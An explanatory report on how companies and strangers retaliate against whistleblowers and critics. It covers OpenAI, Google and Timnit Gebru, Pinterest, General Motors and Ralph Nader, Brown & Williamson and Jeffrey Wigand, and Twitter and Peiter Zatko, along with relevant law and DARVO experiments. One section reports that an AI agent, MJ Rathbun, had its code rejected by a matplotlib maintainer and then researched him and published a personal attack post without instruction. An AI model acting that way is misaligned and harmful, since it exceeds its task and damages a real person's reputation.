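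The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to the Journal, OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. An accusation of discrimination can damage a person's reputation far beyond the AI industry, but the public has no more evidence for this one than for the accusations against the three researchers. Her opposition to the product does not show that the complaint was invented.

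OpenAI's reported use of a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks also dates from February 2026. The three have not claimed that investigators used it on them. AIWI records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called for transparency about the tool and that legal scholars raised questions under California labour law. Its entry contains no explanation from OpenAI. If the single-source report is accurate, the company could search its own systems for leakers months before it asked staff to unlock their phones. The phones gave it access to conversations on private accounts, which the tool could not reach.

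The subpoenas of autumn 2025 affected people who had never worked for OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that had campaigned for California's AI safety bill SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X that Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and that OpenAI had legitimate questions about who was funding its critics. This is a plausible reason to ask about links to Musk but a weaker one to ask about SB 53, because Musk's suit concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. AIWI records that Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, dissented publicly, as few current employees do, and OpenAI did not dismiss him for it at the time.

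OpenAI gave a reason in each of these disputes that outsiders could not fully check. Together, the disputes make a general explanation, such as hostility to critics, more plausible than any one of them would alone. But the list includes only people whose cases reached the press. It leaves out staff who criticised OpenAI and kept their jobs, and staff it dismissed for leaking who had never raised a concern.

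### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Two other insiders spoke out in the autumn of 2026 after leaving by choice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, and his warning spread far beyond the industry. David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, left after more than three years at the company. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes the essay he then wrote for The Atlantic, in which he argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear. He wanted AI labs to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where a single machine failure or human error should not be enough to cause a disaster.

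No documented harassment, doxing or company attack on either man had come to light by the start of December 2026. Within weeks of Coxon's resignation, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both moved closer to the people calling for a slowdown, at least in words, by endorsing the idea of pacing development.

Robinson relied on incidents that were already public and on comparisons with other industries, and Coxon warned about the technology as a whole, so their former employers could disagree without accusing them of leaking. Both men had also already given up their jobs, which left the companies less to take from them. Private threats or blacklisting could still have happened without reaching the press.

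## Google, Timnit Gebru and harassment by people outside the company

After Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020, people who had never worked with her attacked her on Twitter and by email for about three months. Some of them went on to attack her co-authors, her old team and members of the public who took her side. There is no known campaign against Coxon or Robinson, who also left their labs.

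Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and was known for a 2018 study which found that facial-recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women far more often than white men. She wrote a scientific paper about the dangers of a technology Google was building into its products, and told colleagues that the company treated women and Black staff badly. She is a whistleblower only in a broad sense, because she did not reveal a secret or report a crime.

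### The paper and the two emails

The paper was about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Gebru wrote it with colleagues at Google and with Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They discussed the energy and money needed to train these models, and the racism and sexism that the models absorb from internet text. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that many AI researchers who later read the draft found it neither controversial nor remarkable.

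In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru that product leaders and others had judged the paper unacceptable. She gave Gebru about a week to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. Kacholia sent a list of the paper's supposed flaws to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, but told him to read it to Gebru without giving her a copy. According to Gebru's notes, the unnamed reviewers complained that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

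On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia that she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future work. Otherwise, she would leave once she had made sure that her team could cope. The second email, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints in full, went to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain (the company's main AI lab) and their allies. In it, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody with power was accountable for the results, and suggested that they look for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

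Kacholia replied the next day. She turned down the deal, wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, and said that parts of the second email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru learned of it when one of her staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Gebru then tweeted, "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies."

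Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, gave staff a different account. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. He said it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He described Gebru's conditions as an ultimatum and wrote: "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the paper had 128 citations and that her team had sent drafts to many of the people it cited, including some they expected to disagree. She also said she had warned public-relations and policy staff before writing it, and that they had raised no objection in two months.

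Gebru's departure was closer to a dismissal than Dean's account suggests, though his word "resign" has some basis. She had said she would leave if Google refused her terms, but she proposed to do so later, after making arrangements for her team. Google chose an earlier date, and Kacholia gave the mailing-list email, which contained no offer to leave, as the reason for hurrying. No court has ruled on whether Gebru resigned or was dismissed.

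By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called Gebru's dismissal retaliation. Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, ran a script through her work email to collect notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, accusing her of taking confidential documents out of the company.

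### The tweets and emails

On 11 December, Pedro Domingos, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington, began tweeting about Gebru. In posts reproduced by Blavity, he called her defenders "deranged activists" and said she had created "a toxic environment within Google AI". He insisted that Google had not fired her. Goforth (2021) noted in *Men in tech are harassing Black female computer scientist* that he had no apparent inside knowledge. She counted dozens of his tweets at or about Gebru by early February, with several in a day after silences of a week or more.

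Michael Lissack wrote far more. He had been a whistleblower himself, exposing fraud in the municipal bond market in the 1990s while working at the investment bank Smith Barney. He later pleaded guilty to harassing the firm's executives with prank emails and phone calls. *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google* (Schiffer, 2021), in The Verge, gives the fullest account of his part in the Gebru affair. Lissack, who is not an AI expert, read a leaked draft of the paper, emailed Domingos a list of its faults, and published a critique that called it advocacy, not research. He then opened a Twitter account and posted about 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about Gebru. He told her that she had committed "attempted sedition and attempted extortion" and did not belong in any corporate job.

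Anonymous accounts joined in, many of them new. One used the name Jeff Jeffries and a photograph of a Black man, and claimed to work at Google Brain. Another, "Bili Franklin", claimed to be a Latinx product manager at Google. A Google spokesperson told Schiffer that neither person worked there. On 31 December the Franklin account posted screenshots from Blind, a forum where people with a company email address can write anonymously about their employer. The screenshots showed an apparent Google worker calling Gebru unstable. Domingos shared them in January as proof of what people inside Google thought of her. When Bender reported the Franklin account for harassment, Domingos accused her of calling a minority employee a fake because that employee had criticised Gebru. Other anonymous accounts told Gebru to "go back to Africa" or said that Google had hired her only because she was Black. Some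 people accused Domingos of running a fake account, which he denied. Nobody has publicly identified the people who ran the anonymous accounts.

Nobody has counted the emails either, but some of those that Schiffer describes were more personal than the tweets. Lissack:

- wrote to Alex Hanna, a scientist on Gebru's old team, that she was "next";
- reported Bender to her university for research misconduct;
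- emailed Mitchell's former co-workers, after she tweeted that she had lost her health insurance, to suggest that she sign up for Obamacare;
- told a woman who was collecting screenshots of his tweets that "Karma is not a nice lady" and that he had warned her, and then wrote to her husband.

He also tweeted the diversity statement of a doctoral student at the University of Washington, which discussed her mental illness, and wrote that she should get help. The student had criticised an article by Domingos. Another of Gebru's supporters said that after she blocked Lissack, he emailed her screenshots of her own tweets to show that he was still watching.

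Gebru lost her temper in public once, when she told Domingos to go fuck himself, and he used the reply as evidence against an "AI ethicist". She thought he had been trying to provoke her. In the magazine Quillette, he had advised people facing what he called the cancel crowd to goad their opponents into overreaching and to mock them. The campaign did not end Gebru's career, and a year after leaving Google she founded her own research institute. Her supporters learned that if they defended her on Twitter, a stranger might email their employer, a colleague or their spouse.

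### What the two men said in their defence

Domingos told Goforth that Gebru had started the quarrel, that she and others had defamed and harassed him, and that he had a right to defend his reputation. He also said that activists had attacked him through his employer. He told Schiffer that he had grown up in Portugal, which was a dictatorship until the 1970s, and that he feared people who win the power to declare speech harmful would end up using it as tyrants. He was already in a dispute about ethics reviews at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. Anima Anandkumar, a prominent researcher on the other side, had published a list of people who liked his posts so that others could block them. She withdrew it and apologised, so he had some reason to feel under attack.

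Lissack said his only goal was to show that the paper was a poorly written piece of advocacy. He called the tweet about the student's mental illness an error, but defended the messages to the woman with the screenshots, because she had organised a campaign to get him banned and "It had to stop." He said of his time on Twitter, "I'm guilty. It happened. I'll learn from it." He also compared his treatment to the Salem witch trials.

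Harsh criticism of a scientific paper is legitimate, and Lissack's published critique would have been ordinary academic argument if he had stopped there. His messages to relatives, former co-workers and employers had nothing to do with whether language models are dangerous. Domingos's conduct is harder to classify. The published reports describe him making insults and repeating anonymous claims, but not making private threats. Gebru thought he stayed polite enough to avoid blame, and that this encouraged people who were less polite.

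### What Twitter, the universities and Google did

Twitter suspended Lissack's account on 1 February 2021 and restored it eight days later. Domingos welcomed him back. Lissack then made the account private and later deleted it. Neither Schiffer nor Goforth reports that any university, conference or learned society disciplined either man. It is not clear that one could have done much, since Domingos had already retired and George Washington University could not confirm the research post that Lissack claimed to have held there.

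On 1 March, three months after Gebru's exit and a month after Goforth's article, Dean tweeted that neither he nor Google had any connection to Lissack. He said he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who did not want to hear from him, and that such behaviour had no place in science.

Nothing published contradicts Dean. Domingos and Lissack met by email, and neither had any obvious tie to Gebru's work before December 2020. Both had their own reasons to join in. Domingos was in a fight over ethics reviews, and Lissack had a habit of pursuing people whose conduct offended him and had once tried to get a cast member of *The Real Housewives of Atlanta* disbarred. The closest link to Google is the post on Blind, whose author probably had a Google email address, but a hostile post by one employee on an anonymous forum doesn't show that the company was involved.

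Google contributed to the harassment without meaning to. Dean's statement that Gebru had resigned and that her paper was below standard gave strangers an official version to repeat, and Domingos's first tweets repeated it. The claim that she had resigned also let them present her own account as a lie. Dean said nothing about the campaign for months, although people had tagged him in many of the posts. Gebru told Schiffer that he enabled the harassers while keeping his distance from them. Her criticism of his silence is fair, but it is not evidence that he wanted the abuse. A company in this position can easily disown harassers on the first day without conceding anything about why the person left.

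### Ifeoma Ozoma at Pinterest

When a colleague is the harasser, the employer has more control and usually more responsibility. Ifeoma Ozoma, who worked on public policy at the image-sharing site Pinterest, complained that she was underpaid for her job. Time reports that she was 33,675 shares short of what her job description merited, which she says could have been worth close to $2.5 million over four years. After five months of talks with managers and human resources, she hired a lawyer.

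In June 2019, according to The Root, a software engineer at Pinterest leaked material to Project Veritas, a right-wing activist group, and her mobile number and internal emails appeared on extremist forums, including 4chan and 8chan. She told KQED that her full name, photograph and email address also spread to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit. Strangers threatened to rape and kill her, and she kept a gun and moved house.

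Ozoma said that Pinterest dismissed the engineer a week later. According to Gulf Times, she also complained that the company failed to act after the doxing. These statements are compatible because dismissing him did not take her number off the forums or protect her at home. She complained to the state of California of discrimination and racist retaliation, left in May 2020 with six months' salary, and described her experience on Twitter that June. By her account, Pinterest then told reporters that its chief executive had not known about the doxing. She said she had kept the emails because she expected the question to come up.

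It remains unclear whether the engineer exposed Ozoma because of her complaints about pay. The Root includes the doxing among the intimidation that followed those complaints, while Time connects it to his leaks. A court would need to know his motive, because harm unrelated to a report is not retaliation for it. But Ozoma could name the person responsible, and his employer could dismiss him, search his work accounts and be held responsible for its own response. The law sometimes holds an employer responsible for what colleagues do, as it did with Halliburton after the company told Anthony Menendez's co-workers that he had reported it. Gebru had no such recourse against Lissack.

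### Which laws reach strangers

Retaliation law applies to employers, so someone harassed by strangers has to rely on laws that apply to everyone. In the United States these laws are narrow, partly because the First Amendment protects much cruel speech.

Threats are the clearest crime. Federal law punishes a threat to injure someone, sent across state lines, with up to five years in prison. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show that the sender at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. California's test is stricter. The sender must threaten a crime that would cause death or great bodily injury, and must mean the words as a threat. The threat must be so unequivocal, immediate and specific that it seems the sender will carry it out, and the victim must reasonably be in sustained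 fear. Some of the messages to Ozoma may have met these tests, though prosecution would depend on the police finding the senders. "Go back to Africa" does not meet them, and a warning about karma probably does not either. Federal stalking law can cover a course of conduct that causes serious distress without an explicit threat, and prosecutors used it against the eBay employees who terrorised the Steiners.

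Since January 2025 California has also let victims of doxing sue. Under section 1708.89 of its Civil Code, a claimant has to prove that the defendant:

- electronically published the claimant's identifying information, or a harassing message about the claimant, without consent;
- intended to put the claimant in reasonable fear for his or her own safety or that of close family;
- acted in order to bring about, imminently, unwanted physical contact, injury or harassment by someone else;
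- published something likely to produce that result.

A claimant who wins can recover financial losses, compensation for emotional distress, statutory damages of $1,500 to $30,000, punitive damages and legal fees. The court can also order the defendant to stop. Similarly defined conduct has been a misdemeanour in California since 2009, punishable by up to a year in jail.

Purpose is hard to prove. A colleague who leaks a document containing a phone number can say that he wanted to expose the company and did not think about what readers would do with the number. A claimant would need messages or posts showing that he expected and wanted the harassment. In any case, the civil claim came more than five years too late for Ozoma. It would not have helped Gebru much either, because the published accounts mostly describe abuse, not the release of private details.

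A Californian can also ask a court for a restraining order against a person whose repeated conduct seriously alarms or harasses them, serves no legitimate purpose and causes substantial distress. Such an order could more easily cover unwanted emails to a spouse than tweets about a paper, because it cannot restrict protected speech. Lissack lived in Massachusetts, so a Californian judge would first have had to decide whether the court had jurisdiction over him. A defamation claim would also be hard to win, because American courts generally treat "sloppy science" or "toxic" as opinion, and a well-known claimant must prove that the speaker knew a factual claim was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. If the account is anonymous, the target must first persuade a court to make the platform identify the user.

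Suing the platform rarely works, because under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) no "provider or user" of an online service is the publisher of information that somebody else supplied. Gebru therefore could not have held Twitter liable for leaving the abuse up. Prosecutors can still charge a platform with federal crimes, which the immunity does not cover. Section 230 also protects users who pass on other people's words. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. A person who shares anonymous screenshots is thus mostly safe from a defamation claim over their contents, but not over any comment he adds. The same law lets platforms remove posts without much legal risk, so Twitter alone decided to suspend Lissack and to let him back.

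### An attack by an AI agent

Lissack had to write his 2,000 tweets, but in February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun researched and published a personal attack with little human effort. It had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) explains that the project bars AI agents from submitting code directly. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh says the agent researched his past work and personal information, then published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It did so eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which Shambaugh reads as evidence that it was acting on its own. Its anonymous operator later wrote that he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, according to The Decoder's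 *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Nobody can check that, but he had instructed the agent in a personality file not to back down, and he left it running for six days after the attack. He supervised it from day to day mostly with messages a few words long. Shambaugh spent hours writing a rebuttal, and he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) lists the attack among real-world cases of AI systems scheming. Anyone who can set up an agent can now carry out an attack that once required someone as obsessive as Lissack, but responding is no less work for the target. In November 2026 Matias (2026), who studies online communities, was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment. No AI-run campaign against a whistleblower from an AI lab had come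 to light by the start of December.

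## Investigators and dossiers: Ralph Nader, Jeffrey Wigand and Peiter Zatko

Michael Lissack worked alone and, as far as anyone knows, without pay. A company that wants to discredit a critic can pay detectives to search the person's past, lawyers to pull court records and publicists to offer the results to journalists. General Motors and the tobacco company Brown & Williamson both paid for such investigations. Senators, judges and reporters later examined the investigators' work, so the methods are much better documented than anything alleged against an AI lab.

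### General Motors and Ralph Nader

Ralph Nader never worked for General Motors, so he was a critic and not a whistleblower. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, accused American carmakers of putting style and cost ahead of safety. Its first chapter was about GM's Chevrolet Corvair. Lawyers acting for GM had a detective agency investigate Nader, and detectives followed him around Washington. Vincent Gillen, the former FBI agent who headed the agency, questioned Nader's friends and acquaintances by pretending that an employer was thinking of hiring him. According to Nader, the questions covered his politics, religion, sex life and personal habits.

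The operation came out within weeks. Friends told Nader about the odd interviews, and in February 1966 guards at a Senate office building turned away two men who were tailing him, an incident the Washington Post reported. Nader had just testified to a Senate subcommittee on car safety, so anyone harassing him might have been interfering with a congressional witness. On 9 March GM admitted that it had ordered what it called a routine investigation, to find out whether Nader was working for people who were suing over the Corvair. That doesn't explain the questions about his sex life, though a defendant could reasonably want to know about ties to the plaintiffs.

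Two weeks later the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Abraham Ribicoff, called in GM's president, James Roche, who apologised to Nader. Roche denied that GM had used women to entrap him or made threatening phone calls. Ribicoff said that the detectives had found nothing against Nader. Congress passed a national car-safety law that September, and by then Nader was far better known than his book alone would have made him.

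### Which acts invade privacy

Nader sued GM and three others he said had acted as its agents. Two of his four claims were for invasion of privacy, and the others were for deliberately causing him severe emotional distress and for interfering with his livelihood. In *Nader v. General Motors Corp* (1968), a trial judge in the New York Supreme Court refused GM's request to dismiss three of the four. An appeals court agreed that the privacy claims could go ahead. In an opinion reproduced by Midpage, its judges wrote that the detectives had worked with "uninhibited gusto" and held that everything Nader complained of invaded his privacy.

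New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took a narrower view in *Nader v. General Motors Corp* (1970). Chief Judge Fuld assumed that Nader's allegations were true, as a court must when a defendant asks it to dismiss a claim before trial. He applied the law of Washington, D.C., where Nader lived and where most of the events had allegedly taken place.

*The Right to Privacy*, an 1890 Harvard Law Review article by the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis, strongly influenced American privacy law. Nader's lawyers argued that the law protected a person against any interference with his solitude, while GM's lawyers argued that it protected him only against prying into secrets. Fuld sided with GM on this point, holding that a claimant must show that the information sought was confidential and that the defendant's way of seeking it was unreasonably intrusive.

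Applied to Nader's allegations, the test gave these results:

| What Nader alleged | Could it invade his privacy? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tapped his phone and eavesdropped with electronic equipment | Yes | This is plainly intrusive, and GM conceded the point |
| Agents followed and watched him in public | Only if they were "overzealous" | Watching someone in public is lawful, but an agent who got close enough in a bank to see which notes Nader withdrew may have gone too far |
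| Agents interviewed his acquaintances and ran him down | No | He had already told these people what they knew; for the slurs he could sue for defamation |
| Women propositioned him in order to entrap him | No | Nobody was trying to gather confidential information this way |
| Callers threatened and harassed him at home at odd hours | No | The same |

The court did not rule separately on Nader's general charge of a "continuing" and harassing investigation, but said he could still use the interviews, the women and the phone calls to support his claim for emotional distress.

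Judge Breitel agreed that the case should go on but objected to sorting the allegations before a trial. To win on emotional distress, he wrote, Nader would have to show that the defendants meant to make him unhappy rather than to uncover something disgraceful about him, which Breitel thought very difficult and perhaps impossible. His objection points to a gap in the law. Threatening calls fall outside the privacy tort because they gather no information, and a hostile investigation may fall outside the distress tort because its purpose is to gather information. A company that does both can defend each part separately. Breitel suggested that acts which are harmless one by one might invade privacy in combination, and that exhaustive monitoring of someone's public movements might too.

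GM settled in August 1970 for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and Nader spent the money on consumer groups, some of which later campaigned against GM. Because no jury heard the case, the wiretap, the women and the phone calls remain allegations that GM denied, while the investigation and the apology are documented.

Under Fuld's reasoning, a company could pay someone to phone all of a critic's friends and former colleagues and ask about the critic's drinking, debts and love affairs without invading the critic's privacy. An employer that did this to its own worker might still break a law against retaliation, but Nader was not an employee of General Motors.

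### Brown & Williamson and Jeffrey Wigand

Jeffrey Wigand ran research at Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest US cigarette company, and earned $300,000 a year until the company dismissed him in 1993. In August 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the industry's real business was delivering nicotine. That November he testified under oath for Mississippi, which was suing the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. His testimony covered dangerous additives and alleged efforts inside the company to disguise what it knew about addiction.

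For *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), Brenner spent time with Wigand while the campaign against him was at its height. Brown & Williamson had hired the detective firm Investigative Group International, which compiled a dossier of about 500 pages. Wigand told Brenner that the company had also obtained private records from the Louisville courthouse. The company disputed that he had served in Vietnam, though one investigator concluded that he had spent about a month there. Wigand was a perfectionist who kept his letters to businesses that had sold him faulty goods, including one demanding a refund of a cleaning bill for water-damaged items. The company's side used these letters to suggest that he had committed fraud.

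The law firm representing the company also hired John Scanlon, a New York publicist. Brenner writes that his assignment was to spread charges against Wigand that included shoplifting, fraud and spousal abuse. Scanlon told her Wigand was "a habitual liar, a bad, bad guy". By January 1996, a local television reporter had come to ask about Wigand's marriage at the school where he now taught chemistry and Japanese.

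The company's side offered the material to the Wall Street Journal, which checked it and reported on 1 February that many of the serious charges rested on scant or contradictory evidence. At least one, that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting, was untrue. Three days later CBS broadcast its interview with Wigand and an account of the campaign. In the transcript, reprinted in the Congressional Record and available on GovInfo, Mike Wallace tells viewers that the company had paid investigators to probe "every nook and cranny of his life". Wallace was not neutral, because CBS managers had held the interview back for months for fear of a lawsuit and the programme had its own reputation to repair.

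Brown & Williamson had a legitimate interest in Wigand's honesty. He was a witness in a case that could cost the industry billions, and lawyers may question a witness about past dishonesty. A proven fraud would have been relevant to whether a jury should believe his account of conversations that nobody else had heard. His marriage, however, had no bearing on whether an additive was dangerous. In court, Wigand's lawyers could have challenged each charge before the jury weighed it, but he had no such protection when a publicist took the same charges to reporters.

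Surveillance and threats are harder to attribute. In an interview for the Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand goes on the record about ‘The Insider’*, Wigand said that a car followed him constantly until he had its number plate traced to a former FBI agent working for the company. He also described two threatening calls in April 1994, one from the company's tower, though even a call from there would not show who made it or whether any manager knew. He said he found a bullet in his mailbox in January 1996, which the FBI sent an agent to investigate. The Justice Department looked into whether the company and Scanlon had intimidated a witness, an inquiry Brenner described as unprecedented, but it is not known to have led to charges.

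The campaign did not keep Wigand's evidence from the public. The Journal had printed an extract from his Mississippi testimony on 26 January 1996, although a Kentucky judge had temporarily forbidden him to speak about his time at the company. Brown & Williamson continued its suit against him for breach of confidentiality. *Tobacco Lawyers Grill Whistle-Blower Over Diary* (Los Angeles Times, 1996) reports that its lawyers questioned him at length in July about a 43-page diary. In a 1991 entry he had called himself and his colleagues "merchants of death", so if the diary was genuine, his objections predated his dismissal by at least a year. According to *A Life Seriously Damaged by Smoking*, the company dropped its case in June 1997 as a condition of a settlement between the industry and 40 states, and CBS paid his legal bills. Mississippi settled separately the following month, before trial,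 so no jury there had to decide whether to believe him.

Wigand told Brenner that he had lost his family. After the bullet arrived, his wife said he had put them all in danger and asked him to leave the house. He moved into a hotel under another name. His lawyers' investigators worked 16-hour days to document his past so they could answer the charges.

### From a file to a headline

Brown & Williamson gathered information about Jeffrey Wigand, selected the damaging parts, passed them on and shifted attention from his claims to his character. The first step is the least specific to whistleblowers, since employers, banks and opposing lawyers all check people's backgrounds. An investigator who looks through fifty years of anyone's life will probably find a quarrel with a former boss, a bad debt or an ugly divorce.

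Most of the damage comes from what investigators leave out, so they can mislead readers without inventing anything. The letters in Wigand's refund file were presumably all real, but they look like a pattern of false claims to a reader who doesn't know the goods were faulty. Length adds to the effect, since most people assume that 500 pages must contain something damaging.

The sponsor then passes the selected material to people the public trusts more than the company, such as journalists, prosecutors or members of Congress. A newspaper story looks like the newspaper's own finding. Sponsors often ask reporters not to reveal the source.

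By then the public may be discussing the person instead of the report. Brenner told Vanity Fair that the aim was to emphasise "who Wigand was rather than what he knew". She compared this to making him another Mark Fuhrman, the Los Angeles detective whose credibility collapsed when he testified against O. J. Simpson. People find it easier to judge a person's character than the chemistry of tobacco or how well an AI model can be monitored, and a reporter on deadline can describe a troubled marriage in a sentence.

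GM only got as far as gathering material on Nader, because the press discovered its detectives first and they had apparently found nothing worth passing on. Brown & Williamson went through all four steps against Wigand, but it lost control of the campaign when reporters checked the material it had selected before repeating it.

### Peiter Zatko and the research firms

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by Mudge, was head of security at Twitter until it fired him in January 2022. That summer he told US regulators that Twitter's security was dangerously weak and that the company had misled them about it. His disclosure became public in August, while Elon Musk was trying to get out of his agreement to buy Twitter for $44 billion. Zatko testified to the Senate in September.

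Twitter responded to Zatko in its own name. According to TIME, its chief executive, Parag Agrawal, told staff that the company had dismissed Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". He called the disclosure a false narrative, full of inconsistencies, and said Zatko had been responsible for much of the work he was now criticising. According to Columbia Journalism Review, an unnamed person familiar with Zatko's time at Twitter told the Washington Post that the company had investigated his security claims and found them "sensationalistic and without merit". That last statement at least addresses what Zatko reported, whereas poor performance, if real, would be better evidence about his motive than about Twitter's security.

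Meanwhile, strangers began messaging people who had worked with Zatko. Ronan Farrow's report in The New Yorker printed one of the messages, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Peiter Zatko the Twitter whistleblower goes to Washington*. The sender mentioned "a project regarding leadership in tech" and offered to pay for a phone call of 45 to 60 minutes about "a particular individual you may have worked with". According to ABC 17 News' *How a 51-year-old celebrity hacker upended one of the world’s most influential*, the firms contacting them were apparently looking for information, and potentially dirt, on Zatko.

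The messages seemed to come from research-and-advisory companies, which put paying clients in touch with people who know a subject or an industry. Farrow described their clients as investment firms and individuals seeking a financial advantage. The summary identifies no client and does not connect Twitter or Musk to the inquiries. Investors had an obvious reason to ask about Zatko, since anyone who could judge his credibility better than the market stood to make money. Twitter's shares traded well below the price Musk had agreed to pay, and they would fall further if Zatko's claims helped Musk escape the deal.

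An investor of this kind wants something different from what Brown & Williamson bought. A trader who relies on a wrong account of Zatko, whether flattering or damaging, will lose money, so he needs the truth and usually wants to keep it to himself. A company defending itself benefits only from damaging information, and only if other people hear it. A trader who had already bet heavily on the deal might want to influence the outcome by spreading what he learned, but nobody has reported that this happened.

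Zatko may not have felt much of this difference. Former colleagues knew that someone would pay to discuss him, and he could not tell who was asking or why. The firms also gave their clients a degree of anonymity that GM never had, which a company could use to hide its own investigation. Under the reasoning in Nader's case, ordinary interviews like these would probably not invade his privacy, because the colleagues already knew whatever they might say. A former employee who took the money could still breach a confidentiality agreement.

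Zatko said he had not acted out of spite or to harm Twitter, and that he was rooting for its success. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022.

### Experiments on attacking the accuser

Psychologists have tested a related tactic in the laboratory. Jennifer Freyd named it DARVO, short for "deny, attack, reverse victim and offender". People accused of abuse sometimes deny it, attack the accuser's credibility and claim to be the real victim. A company that answers a safety report by calling the author a liar who stole company documents makes similar moves, though its accusations may be true.

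*Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)* (Harsey and Freyd, 2020) reports two experiments. In the first, 316 students at an American university read a short story about violence between a dating couple. An introduction made clear that the violence had happened and had left bruises. Everyone then read the same statement from the victim. Half read a statement in which the abuser used DARVO, and the other half read one in which the abuser took responsibility and showed remorse. The students rated both people from 0 to 3.

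When the abuser used DARVO, the victim's average believability score fell from 2.42 to 2.01, even though the students had been told the facts. The students also rated the victim as more abusive and more to blame, and the abuser as less so. But the abuser's believability score fell further, from 2.15 to 1.40.

Harsey and Freyd got a different result when they repeated the test with 235 students and a story about a professor accused of groping a student. *The Influence of Deny, Attack, Reverse Victim and Offender and Insincere Apologies* (2023) reports that DARVO made the accused man more believable and his accuser less so. Of the students who read his counter-attack, 61% thought he should be punished, compared with 82% of those who did not. The share who were sure his accuser should not be punished was 67% among those who read it and 93% among those who did not, mostly because more of the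 first group were unsure.

Harsey and Freyd suggest that DARVO may work better in cases of sexual violence. Differences between the comparison groups may also explain the change. In 2020 the abuser who didn't use DARVO confessed, which made him believable and backed up the victim's story. In 2023 he either made no statement or said he was sorry if he had made the student uncomfortable. Neither experiment included a man who denied the accusation without attacking anyone, so neither can show how much the attack adds to a plain denial. An innocent person also has to deny the accusation, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how often innocent people use DARVO.

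*Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of calling an accused person the victim. In five experiments, 2,941 American adults read invented news reports about sexual assault, domestic violence or a police shooting, some of which did so. In the first experiment, support for a student accused of assault rose from 2.35 to 2.77 on a scale of 0 to 6 when he or a friend called him a victim of false allegations, and it made little difference which of them said it. His accuser had far more support, at 4.08. Across the experiments, the effect was reliable mainly among people who mentioned the victim language when asked what had influenced them. In the first experiment, only 36.5% of those who had read such language mentioned it. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that some readers supported the judge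 Brett Kavanaugh less when a report called him a victim.

These experiments suggest that a counter-attack can move a minority of observers and leave others unsure. That may be enough for a company if its critic needs a regulator, an editor or a jury to act. The experiments don't measure the effect of a campaign like Brown & Williamson's. Most of the readers in the DARVO studies were young women at university, the effects were mostly modest, and each reader saw one short text once. The stories included no whistleblowers or companies. A real campaign may last for months, which could make it more persuasive but also gives reporters time to check the claims.

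Attacks on a person's credibility may sway officials as well. Harsey and Freyd cite a study of sexual-assault reports to the Los Angeles police, in which officers were ten times as likely to declare a report unfounded if the victim had a history of mental illness, and three times as likely if someone had questioned the victim's moral character. Some of those reports may have been unfounded, so the figures don't prove prejudice, but they suggest why someone compiling a dossier would want to include a psychiatric history.

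Warning people about the tactic seems to help. In the second 2020 experiment, 360 students read a man's DARVO response to an accusation of sexual assault, and 241 of them also read a paragraph explaining the tactic. Those 241 found the accuser more believable and the man less so, and 5% of them wanted her punished, compared with 13% of the others. But the warning could also make readers unfair to an innocent person, because the students had no way to tell a false denial from a true one.

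### Why attacks backfire

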